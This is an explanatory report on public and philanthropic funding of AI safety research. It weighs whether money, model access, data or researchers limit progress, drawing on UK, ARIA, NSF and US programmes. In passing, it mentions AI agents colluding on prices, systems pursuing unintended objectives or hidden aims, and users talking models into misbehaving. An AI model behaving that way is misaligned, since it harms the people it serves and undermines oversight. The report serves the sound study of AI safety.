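# Government funding for AI safety research: is the bottleneck money, or access to models, data and people?

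## Who pays for AI safety research, and what would count as a bottleneck

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that still happen. Alignment research, one large subfield, covers how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human oversight.

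For years the field was small, and private donors paid for most of it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grants that its author last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate of about $9 million for total spending in 2017. Government money became noticeable in 2023, when the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, planned to spend $20 million over two years, a quarter of it from a foundation. Budgets have grown since, and people disagree about whether money is still the bottleneck. A university group with a full grant may have no way to examine the models it most wants to study, and a well-funded institute may be unable to find people to hire.

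### Four kinds of funder

Among governments, the UK spends heavily. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before and after release and gives grants to outside researchers. In July 2026 ministers broke up the science and technology department, which had housed AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Before the move, AISI listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced a further £120 million for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*. The UK also funds research through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes about half of the government's research spending, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a £59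 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and also began as the AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

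Foundations began funding AI safety research before governments did. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its giving for AI safety at about $46 million in 2023, while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts its giving for technical work on alignment and oversight, a narrower category, at about $12 million in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the science charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also make substantial grants. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals, with a median of $25,000.

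Frontier companies, the few firms that develop the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three employ their own safety teams and also fund outside researchers. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, an AISI-led grant programme whose £27 million comes from governments, foundations and companies. Unlike every other funder, frontier companies also decide who may examine their models.

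Universities pay professors and doctoral students and provide the buildings. Their own contribution is the hardest to measure, because many academic safety groups depend on foundation grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates it at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The range is so wide mostly because it is unclear which academic work counts as safety research.

### What a project needs

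An AI safety project needs money, skilled people, data and access to a model. The money pays for salaries and compute, the computing power used to run experiments. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it offered grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services.

Researchers' level of access to a model varies widely. A language model consists of weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. While it runs, it also produces internal activity that researchers can record with permission. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They can still learn a good deal by running sets of test questions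 or trying to talk the model into misbehaving.

White-box access lets researchers inspect a model's weights and internal activity, and usually retrain it. They can do interpretability research, which traces how the model arrives at an answer. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. There are also intermediate levels of access, which evaluators debate at length.

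An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights without the underlying datasets and code. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, by 3 to 12 months according to the Singapore Consensus.

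Data here means the records companies hold of what they trained a model on, what users ask it, and what went wrong after release. Authors disagree on whether access to data is separate from model access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, counts training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper, Kolt and colleagues put data and documentation in a separate category. Treating data separately is more useful for finding bottlenecks, because a company can grant either kind of access without the other. For example, someone studying whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier needs conversation logs and has little use for the model's weights.

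*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, finds a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them.

### A formula for the binding constraint

People in the field use the word "bottleneck" loosely. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, an essay on career choice, defines it as the resource a field most needs in order to make progress, and its candidates include new ideas and political capital as well as funding. For comparing budgets with access agreements a tighter definition helps. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise research output most while the other inputs stay as they are. In the simplest case:

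projects completed = the smallest of (money ÷ cost per project, researchers ÷ researchers per project, access places ÷ places per project)

An access place is permission for one team to study a frontier model in as much depth as its project requires. Data would be a fourth term of the same form.

In an invented example, a programme has £27 million and each project costs £450,000, so it can fund 60 projects. (The Alignment Project also has £27 million and 60 projects in its first round, but the other figures here are made up, including the cost per project.) There are 90 suitable researchers and each project needs two, which is enough for 45 projects. Companies offer 30 access places, one per project, so the programme completes only 30 projects and leaves half its money unspent.

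| Invented scenario | Money allows | People allow | Access allows | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Budget doubled to £54 million | 120 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| 15 more access places | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 more access places | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| 30 more access places and 30 more researchers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Doubling the budget adds no projects, while each of the first fifteen extra access places adds one. A sixteenth adds none, because the programme has run out of researchers. So a claim that access, or money, "is the bottleneck" holds only for a given date and given quantities of each resource, because once one shortage is relieved enough, another becomes the bottleneck.

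The formula is too rigid in at least two ways. First, it ignores that projects have different needs. The first 60 projects in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics, and a proof about learning algorithms may not need a frontier model. If 15 of the 45 projects the researchers could staff need no such model, the 30 access places are enough for the rest, and the bottleneck becomes people instead of access. A funder can therefore change its own bottleneck by choosing different projects, though this might leave the most urgent questions unstudied.

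### What money can turn into

The formula also treats the inputs as fixed, but funders can use money to get more of some of the others. They can buy compute almost at once. Adding people takes longer. A higher salary can draw a good engineer from another industry within months, but experienced supervisors take years to train, and a grant cannot shorten that by much.

Access is harder to classify because money buys some kinds more readily than others. Researchers can pay for black-box use of any model on public sale, and companies sometimes provide it free. The British budget package of October 2026 included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. Credits cover the use of a model, but they do not give researchers its weights or, by themselves, access to models the company has not yet released. AISI does test models before release, which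 it attributes to close collaboration with the companies, and its budget pays for the testing staff.

Money can still help here. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, identify two burdens on a company that lets outsiders in: the risk that secrets leak, and the staff time needed for supervision and safeguards. A funder could pay for the staff time and some of the security. In the invented programme, suppose a company would open each further place for £150,000. Fifteen more places would cost £2.25 million and 45 projects would cost £20.25 million, so the programme could grow from 30 projects to 45 and still have £4.5 million left. If the company refuses at any price, a decision the funder does not control, the programme stays at 30. Much of the argument over money and access depends on what companies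 would charge for access and how long it would take to arrange.

### The signs of each shortage, and how they mislead

Nobody can observe the terms of the formula directly, so people who argue about the bottleneck look for symptoms:

- If money is short, funders turn down proposals that they judge to be good.
- If access is short, researchers move their studies to weaker models or drop them.
- If data is short, important questions go without evidence even though methods for answering them exist.
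- If people are short, posts stay open or funds go unspent.

Rejections are easy to count, but they can be misleading as evidence of a shortage of money. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another, and the field's need for money probably didn't change that much within a year. The rate also depends on the mix of applicants and how strict the judges are. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, had 460 applicants in summer 2023 and took about 60. A shortage of funds seems unlikely to explain this, because the programme cost less than $1 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suggests that too few people are able to act as mentors. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and similarly concluded that a bottleneck in the talent pipeline makes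 employers extremely selective, which keeps promising candidates out. The field can therefore turn away many applicants and still be severely short of people, if the people it lacks are senior.

Funds can also remain unspent because of payment schedules. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, its Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, pays monthly in arrears after researchers report on their milestones. Money in such a scheme stays in the government's account for months after a team starts work, even if the team has no trouble hiring.

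A shortage of access is the hardest to see from outside. A researcher who knows that no company will share its model does not usually apply for a grant to study it. The researcher instead proposes a study on an open-weight model and asks for salaries and compute, so a funder who reads only the applications will find evidence of a need for money. A funder can also make the opposite mistake and assume that researchers who use open-weight models lack access to others, when some prefer them because anyone can repeat the experiment. A shortage of data is similarly hard to detect, since a question may lack evidence because companies withhold their records or because nobody has tried very hard to answer it.

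One shortage can also cause another. Donors may hold back because few people have promising projects, so that a lack of people looks like a lack of money, or the people may be missing because nobody paid to train them. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* offers a test that avoids some of this difficulty, which is to ask whether the field would gain more from one additional talented researcher or from that person's salary, say $100,000. The salary is the better choice if talent is plentiful, since it soon hires someone just as good, but it would go unspent if talent is scarce. A similar test could be used for access. A university group could say whether it would rather have another £450,000 or three months with the weights of a frontier model, and a group of theorists would probably answer differently from a group that studies deception in deployed systems.

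## What public grant programmes have funded and what they have produced

Since 2023, public funders in Britain and the United States have chosen more than 100 AI safety projects to fund, and these give some idea of what money can achieve without special access to companies' models. Funders announce awards of money and computing straight away, but the resulting papers and software can take years. Any effects, such as a developer changing how it trains a model or a regulator adopting a test, come later still. The public record therefore contains far more about awards than about results.

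### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 as a fund of over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Its partners included the public bodies UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and private organisations such as Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several smaller funders had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million.

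Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. On the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, AISI also offers cloud computing, investment from private funders, advice from its own alignment researchers, and credits for using models through an API (a paid channel that programs use to send requests to a model). The website does not list white-box access to frontier models or early access to unreleased ones. AISI tells job applicants on the same website that its staff have "priority access to top models", but its offer to grantees does not include this.

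AISI set out a two-stage application process in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. AISI then paired each shortlisted team with a research sponsor, who had four weeks to help improve the proposal before a separate panel assessed it. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

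The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Fewer than 8% of applicants got a grant, but 59% of those who reached the second stage did. Most rejections therefore came after the short first form, and AISI's timetable allowed only a week for screening. This rejection rate, like those of other funders, is weak evidence that money was short. The 41 unsuccessful finalists are more informative, but AISI did not say in its announcement how many of them it would have funded with a larger budget.

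OpenAI's description of its donation suggests that AISI was short of money, with more good proposals than it could fund. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not change the selection process but increased the number of vetted, high-quality projects that the round could fund. If 60 projects shared £27 million equally, each would get £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 of them. A donor has some interest in making its gift sound decisive, but OpenAI's claim is consistent with the timing, since AISI announced the new partners and the 60 awards together.

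It is unclear whether AISI has awarded all of the £27 million. On 20 February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that some £27 million would "now be made available", with grants for 60 projects in eight countries and a second round to follow. By August, however, the fund's website stated that over £27 million had gone to over 60 projects in the first round alone. The later version is plausible because the average grant would be about £450,000, well within the permitted range, but it would leave little for a second round unless partners added more. If the February version is accurate, some of the money may not have been awarded yet. The total may also include the cloud credits, in which case researchers would receive less than the full amount in cash.

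AISI promised in February that applications for the second round would open in summer 2026, but by August it was telling visitors in a notice that a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI gave no reason in the notice but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. Teams that narrowly missed the first round will probably have to look elsewhere or wait.

### Three funded projects and the access they need

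AISI described three of the 60 projects to illustrate their range. It did not say what model access the three need, but their methods allow a reasonable guess.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of the design tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it pursues hidden aims. Because LawZero is developing its own system, it needs computing power, engineers and training data much more than access to the internals of another developer's model. It might start from an open-weight model.

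Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design and information design, the branches of economics that study rules, incentives and what each party knows. They will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", in which a developer deliberately makes an AI system forget things. This may offer ways of shaping its behaviour that have no equivalent among people. Most of this is theory that the researchers could do without access to a model, but checking whether real systems adapt to users as predicted would probably require usage records.

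At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The team's alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, behaves according to a known probability distribution. The researchers will test "at meaningful scale" whether the added predictability lets them steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. The experiment is about how training unfolds, so the team needs enough compute to train models itself, and the weights of a finished frontier model would be of limited use. Eventually someone would have to try the method on a frontier-scale training run, which few organisations outside the frontier companies could afford.

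None of the three appears to depend on white-box access to a closed frontier model. AISI picked them to show variety, so they may not be typical of the other 57. Transformer also reported at the launch that the fund would cover interpretability and control, where access can matter more. Even a full list would not show how much research the lack of access prevents, because researchers seldom propose to study models they cannot get, and AISI's reviewers also assessed proposals on feasibility. OpenAI argued that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, and it presented its grant as support for conceptual and exploratory work that others can do outside those companies.

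### AISI's smaller grants

The Systemic Safety Grants were the first scheme AISI delivered. They focus less on AI models than on the hospitals, workplaces and infrastructure where people use them. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, AISI announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, worth at most £4 million in total. AISI received over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI made the final choice. The success rate was below 7%, close to that of the Alignment Project. The process took a lot of expert time for a small scheme, with more than seven external reviewers for every project funded.

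The projects vary widely. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology is studying whether AI models can work out where someone took a photograph, and what that means for privacy. Other projects deal with AI in judicial decisions, AI in high-hazard industries, and disinformation during security incidents. The photograph study can probably proceed with black-box access, since it examines what a model can infer from an image. Macrae's work needs cooperation from the organisations where incidents happen, which better model access would not provide.

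The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 to universities and nonprofits in any country. The timetable was quick for a public grant: two to four weeks for the first sift, about two more to improve the proposal with an AISI researcher, and a decision within four weeks of the full application. AISI also required that the research "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Its grants page describes the fund's terms but lists no awards, so readers cannot tell from it whether the winning projects met that condition.

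### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI has the largest budget of these programmes, £59 million, and its purpose has changed the most. Its central method is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system behaves as required. If a neural network helps to control a power grid, for example, researchers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system then searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object which proves that the controller meets the specification. The search may be vast, but checking the certificate takes little computation, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People still have to trust the specification and the model of the grid, because a blackout could still happen if the model is wrong, even when the proof is valid.

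ARIA published its first plan in early 2024. It wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under such guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), a call for proposals, described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI while people used it. ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning. It also funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare their bids.

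In November 2025 ARIA stopped the competition, shortly before the application deadline. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Paying a dedicated team to develop the abilities the programme needed had become much less valuable, because many of those abilities would soon be available anyway. Dalrymple had also come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would pick no winner.

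Nora Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, then became director, as ARIA announced in *Term-limited by design* (2026). In a revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also judged that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

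ARIA had £18 million ready and teams preparing to bid for it, but it withdrew the money because companies were about to make much of the research redundant. This case doesn't fit well into the argument over money, access and people. Research funding can lose its value while the funder is still choosing recipients. The risk is greatest for projects that try to build what frontier companies are also building. It is smaller for a project like Bergemann and Morris's, whose subject will still be relevant after the next model comes out.

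The cybersecurity call that followed, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" will each get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build important software components with machine-checked proofs of their key security properties. In each eight-week cycle, they build and verify for six weeks, a separate "red team" spends a week trying to break the result, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what happened and picking a harder target. The case for using AI is that verification by hand is very slow. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

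ARIA expects each blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on compute per cycle. A project of 10 to 15 months has room for five to eight cycles, so compute could cost £1 million to £1.6 million, or more than 40% of a typical grant. The teams use AI models as tools rather than studying their internals, so money can buy most of what they need. The people may be harder to find, since each small team has to combine expertise in security, formal proof and AI. ARIA runs a matching service for applicants who lack one of these skills.

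ARIA planned to choose the first teams by 31 July 2026 and have them start on 1 September. On 3 December, ARIA still said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would announce them "in the coming months", though the teams may already have started work.

The change of course also makes ARIA's £59 million a poor measure of British spending on alignment. When the Alignment Project began, the publication Transformer noted that its £15 million was much smaller than ARIA's programme. That comparison is less apt now because, although some of ARIA's targets are AI systems, such as the software on which models run, a growing part of the programme aims to secure ordinary software against attackers who use AI.

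### The National Science Foundation's programme, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023 the NSF issued the call for proposals for the oldest of these programmes, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. The call was worth $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, from a medical tool to a self-driving car. Teams could request up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. In the first round, the NSF gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, an average of about $1 million each.

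| Main subject | First-round projects, by lead institutions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and other autonomous machines | Princeton; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina | 4 |
| Vehicles | Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta | 2 |
| Power systems | Virginia Tech with Berkeley | 1 |
| Generative models | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois | 2 |
| General learning methods | Wisconsin; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State | 2 |

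Some of these classifications are matters of judgement. Princeton's safety monitor covers self-driving cars as well as home robots. The NSF's summary of the Nebraska project mentions only autonomous systems, but the abstract that Augusta University published under the project's title, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, is about collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The Pennsylvania and Berkeley team used the example of a four-legged robot that has mostly walked on flat ground to explain its work to the GRASP Lab, Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. However one sorts the borderline cases, about seven of the 11 projects concern physical machines and infrastructure, and only two are mainly about generative AI.

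The call's requirements seem to explain this better than lack of access to frontier models, although a university team would have struggled to examine the inside of a leading chatbot in May 2023, when first-round proposals were due. Every proposal had to define safety precisely for the whole system, list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold, and include a plan for testing it. The NSF would return proposals for larger projects without review unless they included experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Someone who works on drones can meet these terms fairly easily, for example by defining safety as staying a certain distance from obstacles in winds up to a certain speed. It is much harder to specify when a chatbot's answers are safe, because that depends on who is asking and why.

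Some of the programme's own researchers gave a similar account after meeting other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) write that autonomous control and robotics were the catalyst for the programme. They write that safety is just as important for chatbots and clinical advice, but less well defined.

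The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out much of the work on users who trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers. It still left room for some research on language models. The NSF expressly invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of learned models to find behaviour that black-box testing would miss, and it mentioned systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, a central worry in alignment research. An alignment researcher could have applied, but would have had to fit the work into a form better suited to a control systems engineer.

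Some second-round awards under the same call funded work on language models. In September 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois for monitoring, improving and certifying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Another award in the programme, listed on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems, is for combining learning that relies on an explicit model of the environment with learning that works without one. Two projects are too few to establish a trend, but the Illinois award shows that the call's wording discouraged work on language models without preventing it.

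The NSF now lists the programme as archived. Its longest grants run for four years, so some projects could continue into 2027 or 2028.

### The multi-agent call of June 2026

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, two foundations (Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation) and the public agency ARIA issued a joint call offering up to $10 million for multi-agent safety research, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The call funds research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents, systems that act on behalf of different people and organisations, interact. Two agents that each behave well in testing might collude on prices with each other, or many agents might trigger a sudden burst of trading. Most safety tests would miss these problems because they examine one model at a time.

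The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, each lasting one or two years. Applicants could propose realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, trials of systems that agents use to identify themselves and build reputations, or ways to monitor agents after release. Unusually, they also have to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which might spare the funders a reversal like ARIA's. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to notify winners in autumn 2026.

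A grant can pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, software engineers and cloud computing. The guidelines mention no special access to models, even though one of the funders develops some of the most capable ones. That may not matter much for many of these projects. A researcher who wants to know whether agents collude can run hundreds of copies of a commercial model in a simulated market, and the main obstacle is the cost. But monitoring agents in the real world requires records of what they do, and the companies and customers who run the agents hold those records.

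### From awards to effects

In its 2023 call, the NSF said it would count the programme a success if developers of future systems could explain in plain terms why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable conditions, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Meeting this demanding standard would require developers to use the research, which is harder to trace than the research outputs. Two talks scheduled for the Pennsylvania workshop, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, had the same titles as first-round projects. These were the University of Virginia's work on rare scenarios that make self-driving software fail, and the Illinois and South Carolina project on autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes. Alur and colleagues then turned the workshop's discussions into a research agenda. The talks and agenda are evidence that researchers are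 doing the work and sharing it, but not that developers such as car makers test their software differently as a result.

ARIA's theory teams are meant to produce a single dissertation-length document that defines the languages for describing systems, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several of these projects as closed and others as active. Ammann's reading list for the programme includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the active projects. Their paper is about proving that a large system is stable by proving things about its parts, which is close to what ARIA asked for. The grants may well have funded the paper, but its inclusion on the reading list does not establish that.

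ARIA's accounts make its spending much easier to follow than its results. A spending disclosure from ARIA (2026) records the amount, length and date of a six-month grant of £186,017 to Timaeus Research for Safeguarded AI. The first performance objective listed in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) was to launch first calls for seven new programmes, and ARIA launched eight. That is a fair measure of whether a young agency is getting its work done, but it doesn't measure whether the research proves useful.

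AISI will eventually have better evidence on the Alignment Project, because each team must submit a final report on its findings and AISI will check whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. Most of the projects are too recent for this process to have revealed much, as AISI announced the awards less than ten months ago. The Systemic Safety Grants are further along. AISI expected them to produce insights within 12 months of the announcement, and its grants page lists them as in their delivery period.

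In a few years, AISI could estimate what its grants added by comparing the 60 winners with the 41 finalists who got nothing. Final reports can establish that teams did what they promised, but not what would have happened without the money. If many of the 41 did their research anyway with other funding, the grants added less than their outputs suggest. If most of them dropped it, money was probably a constraint for projects of this kind. The comparison would be imperfect, since the winners presumably had stronger proposals, but it would be far better evidence than a count of the winners' papers.

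Outsiders can check some of the effects of public research money. In the 2010s HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, paid for formally verified software and had professional attackers try to break into vehicles running it, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The attackers failed to breach the verified parts. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, and ARIA's red team is meant to supply similar evidence every eight weeks. By the end of 2027 it should be fairly clear whether the blue teams' software survives attack.

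Alignment research is harder to test. A new optimiser or a theory of incentives may look promising on paper and on small models, but researchers can't learn whether it works on the most capable systems without trying it on one. If that system is a closed frontier model, whoever runs the test must work for the company that developed it or have the company's permission.

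## The case that money is the constraint

Plenty of safety research can be done without a frontier company's permission. People who think money is the main constraint say that much of this work goes undone because nobody pays for the salaries and computing. Companies spend far more on building AI than anyone spends on outside safety research, public bodies have small budgets for testing the systems those companies build, and funders turn down good proposals.

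When Resolution, an alignment nonprofit established in June 2026, announced a large grant that July, its staff wrote that an "enormous difference in capital" between nonprofits and frontier companies had long hampered the field. They think the companies may build superintelligence within a few years, because the companies have more resources and can test ideas faster. Resolution hopes to keep up in a similar way, by giving close-knit teams of well-paid researchers a lot of compute.

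Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That would fund AISI for about 900 years at its listed budget of £66 million a year. A gap this large doesn't prove that safety research is short of money, because some research, such as a proof about learning algorithms, costs only a few salaries however much companies spend on data centres.

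The gap matters more because outside groups hire from the same pool as the companies and buy the same kind of computing. When companies bid up the price of either, each project costs more. A £27 million programme can pay for 60 projects at £450,000 each, but only 45 at £600,000. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but it does not expect to match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

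### Public budgets in 2026

The US testing centre has the smallest budget for the size of its job. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, when it was still called CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and could appropriate less.

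The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He argued that the smaller sum would not cover the centre's responsibilities, but then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

Obernolte acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, so the $100 million was a judgement about the size of the task. He did not present it as the cost of particular work the centre had been unable to afford. He also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the cap stays, the centre will not be able to hire more of the staff it most needs after reaching it, even with more money.

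AISI is much better funded. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's June 2025 spending plans allotted it £240 million. Over four years that would be £60 million a year, close to the £66 million that AISI lists. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million. That is about $161 million, by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), or 16 times what Congress gave CAISI for a year.

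HM Treasury did not say over what period the new money would be spent. Spending it in one year would almost triple AISI's budget, while spreading it over four years would add £30 million a year, or about 45%. The stated purposes are testing, research and technical standards, with no mention of grants to outsiders. AISI could therefore grow a great deal without making it easier for a university group to get funding.

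The same announcement included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in software and £60 million for cyber defence. AISI's funding is 29% of the total for the four security items. The headline figure had grown further by Budget day on 28 October, when *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. Much of that money supports chip design, investment in British companies and other work that has little to do with making AI models safe.

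Headline figures are even less informative in the United States. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion, about 500 times CAISI's appropriation, to promote the use of AI in scientific discovery through research awards, datasets and facilities. The money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), while total federal funding for research is set to fall in 2027. When members of Congress asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up, he was not aware of the details.

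An American university group that studies AI safety may therefore find it harder to get federal money in a year when the government announces billions for AI. The group could apply for some of the $5 billion, but would probably have to present its work as a contribution to physics or biology.

Obernolte also worries about universities, mainly because computing is expensive. At the June meeting the committee voted 29–0 for his bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The pilot, which began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools. Without it, Obernolte said, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

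### What refusals can show

It is harder to show that funders reject good proposals for lack of money. The Alignment Project awarded 60 grants, funding about 7.5% of all applicants and 59% of the teams that AISI shortlisted. The lower rate makes money look scarcer, but neither rate measures how many good projects went without funding.

AISI's 7.5% acceptance rate depends heavily on who applies, so it doesn't show how many good projects went unfunded. Another 800 hopeless applications would have halved the rate without any loss to research. AISI rejected about 700 applications at the first stage. If one in ten of those deserved a grant, AISI turned away 70 good projects, more than it funded, but if only one in a hundred did, it turned away seven.

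The 59% is more useful because AISI's reviewers had examined full proposals by then. A lack of money could have excluded at most 41 projects at that stage, the finalists who got nothing. If they needed an average of £450,000 each, funding all of them would have cost about £18.5 million, or 15% of the new money HM Treasury has since announced for AISI. The real shortfall was probably smaller, since reviewers presumably rejected some of them on merit.

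But AISI's budget may also have affected how many teams it shortlisted. Every shortlisted team took up the time of an AISI researcher and a review panel, so AISI had good reason to shortlist only as many teams as it could hope to fund. With twice the money, it might have shortlisted 200. The success rate among finalists could then still have been about 59%, even though many more good projects would have received grants.

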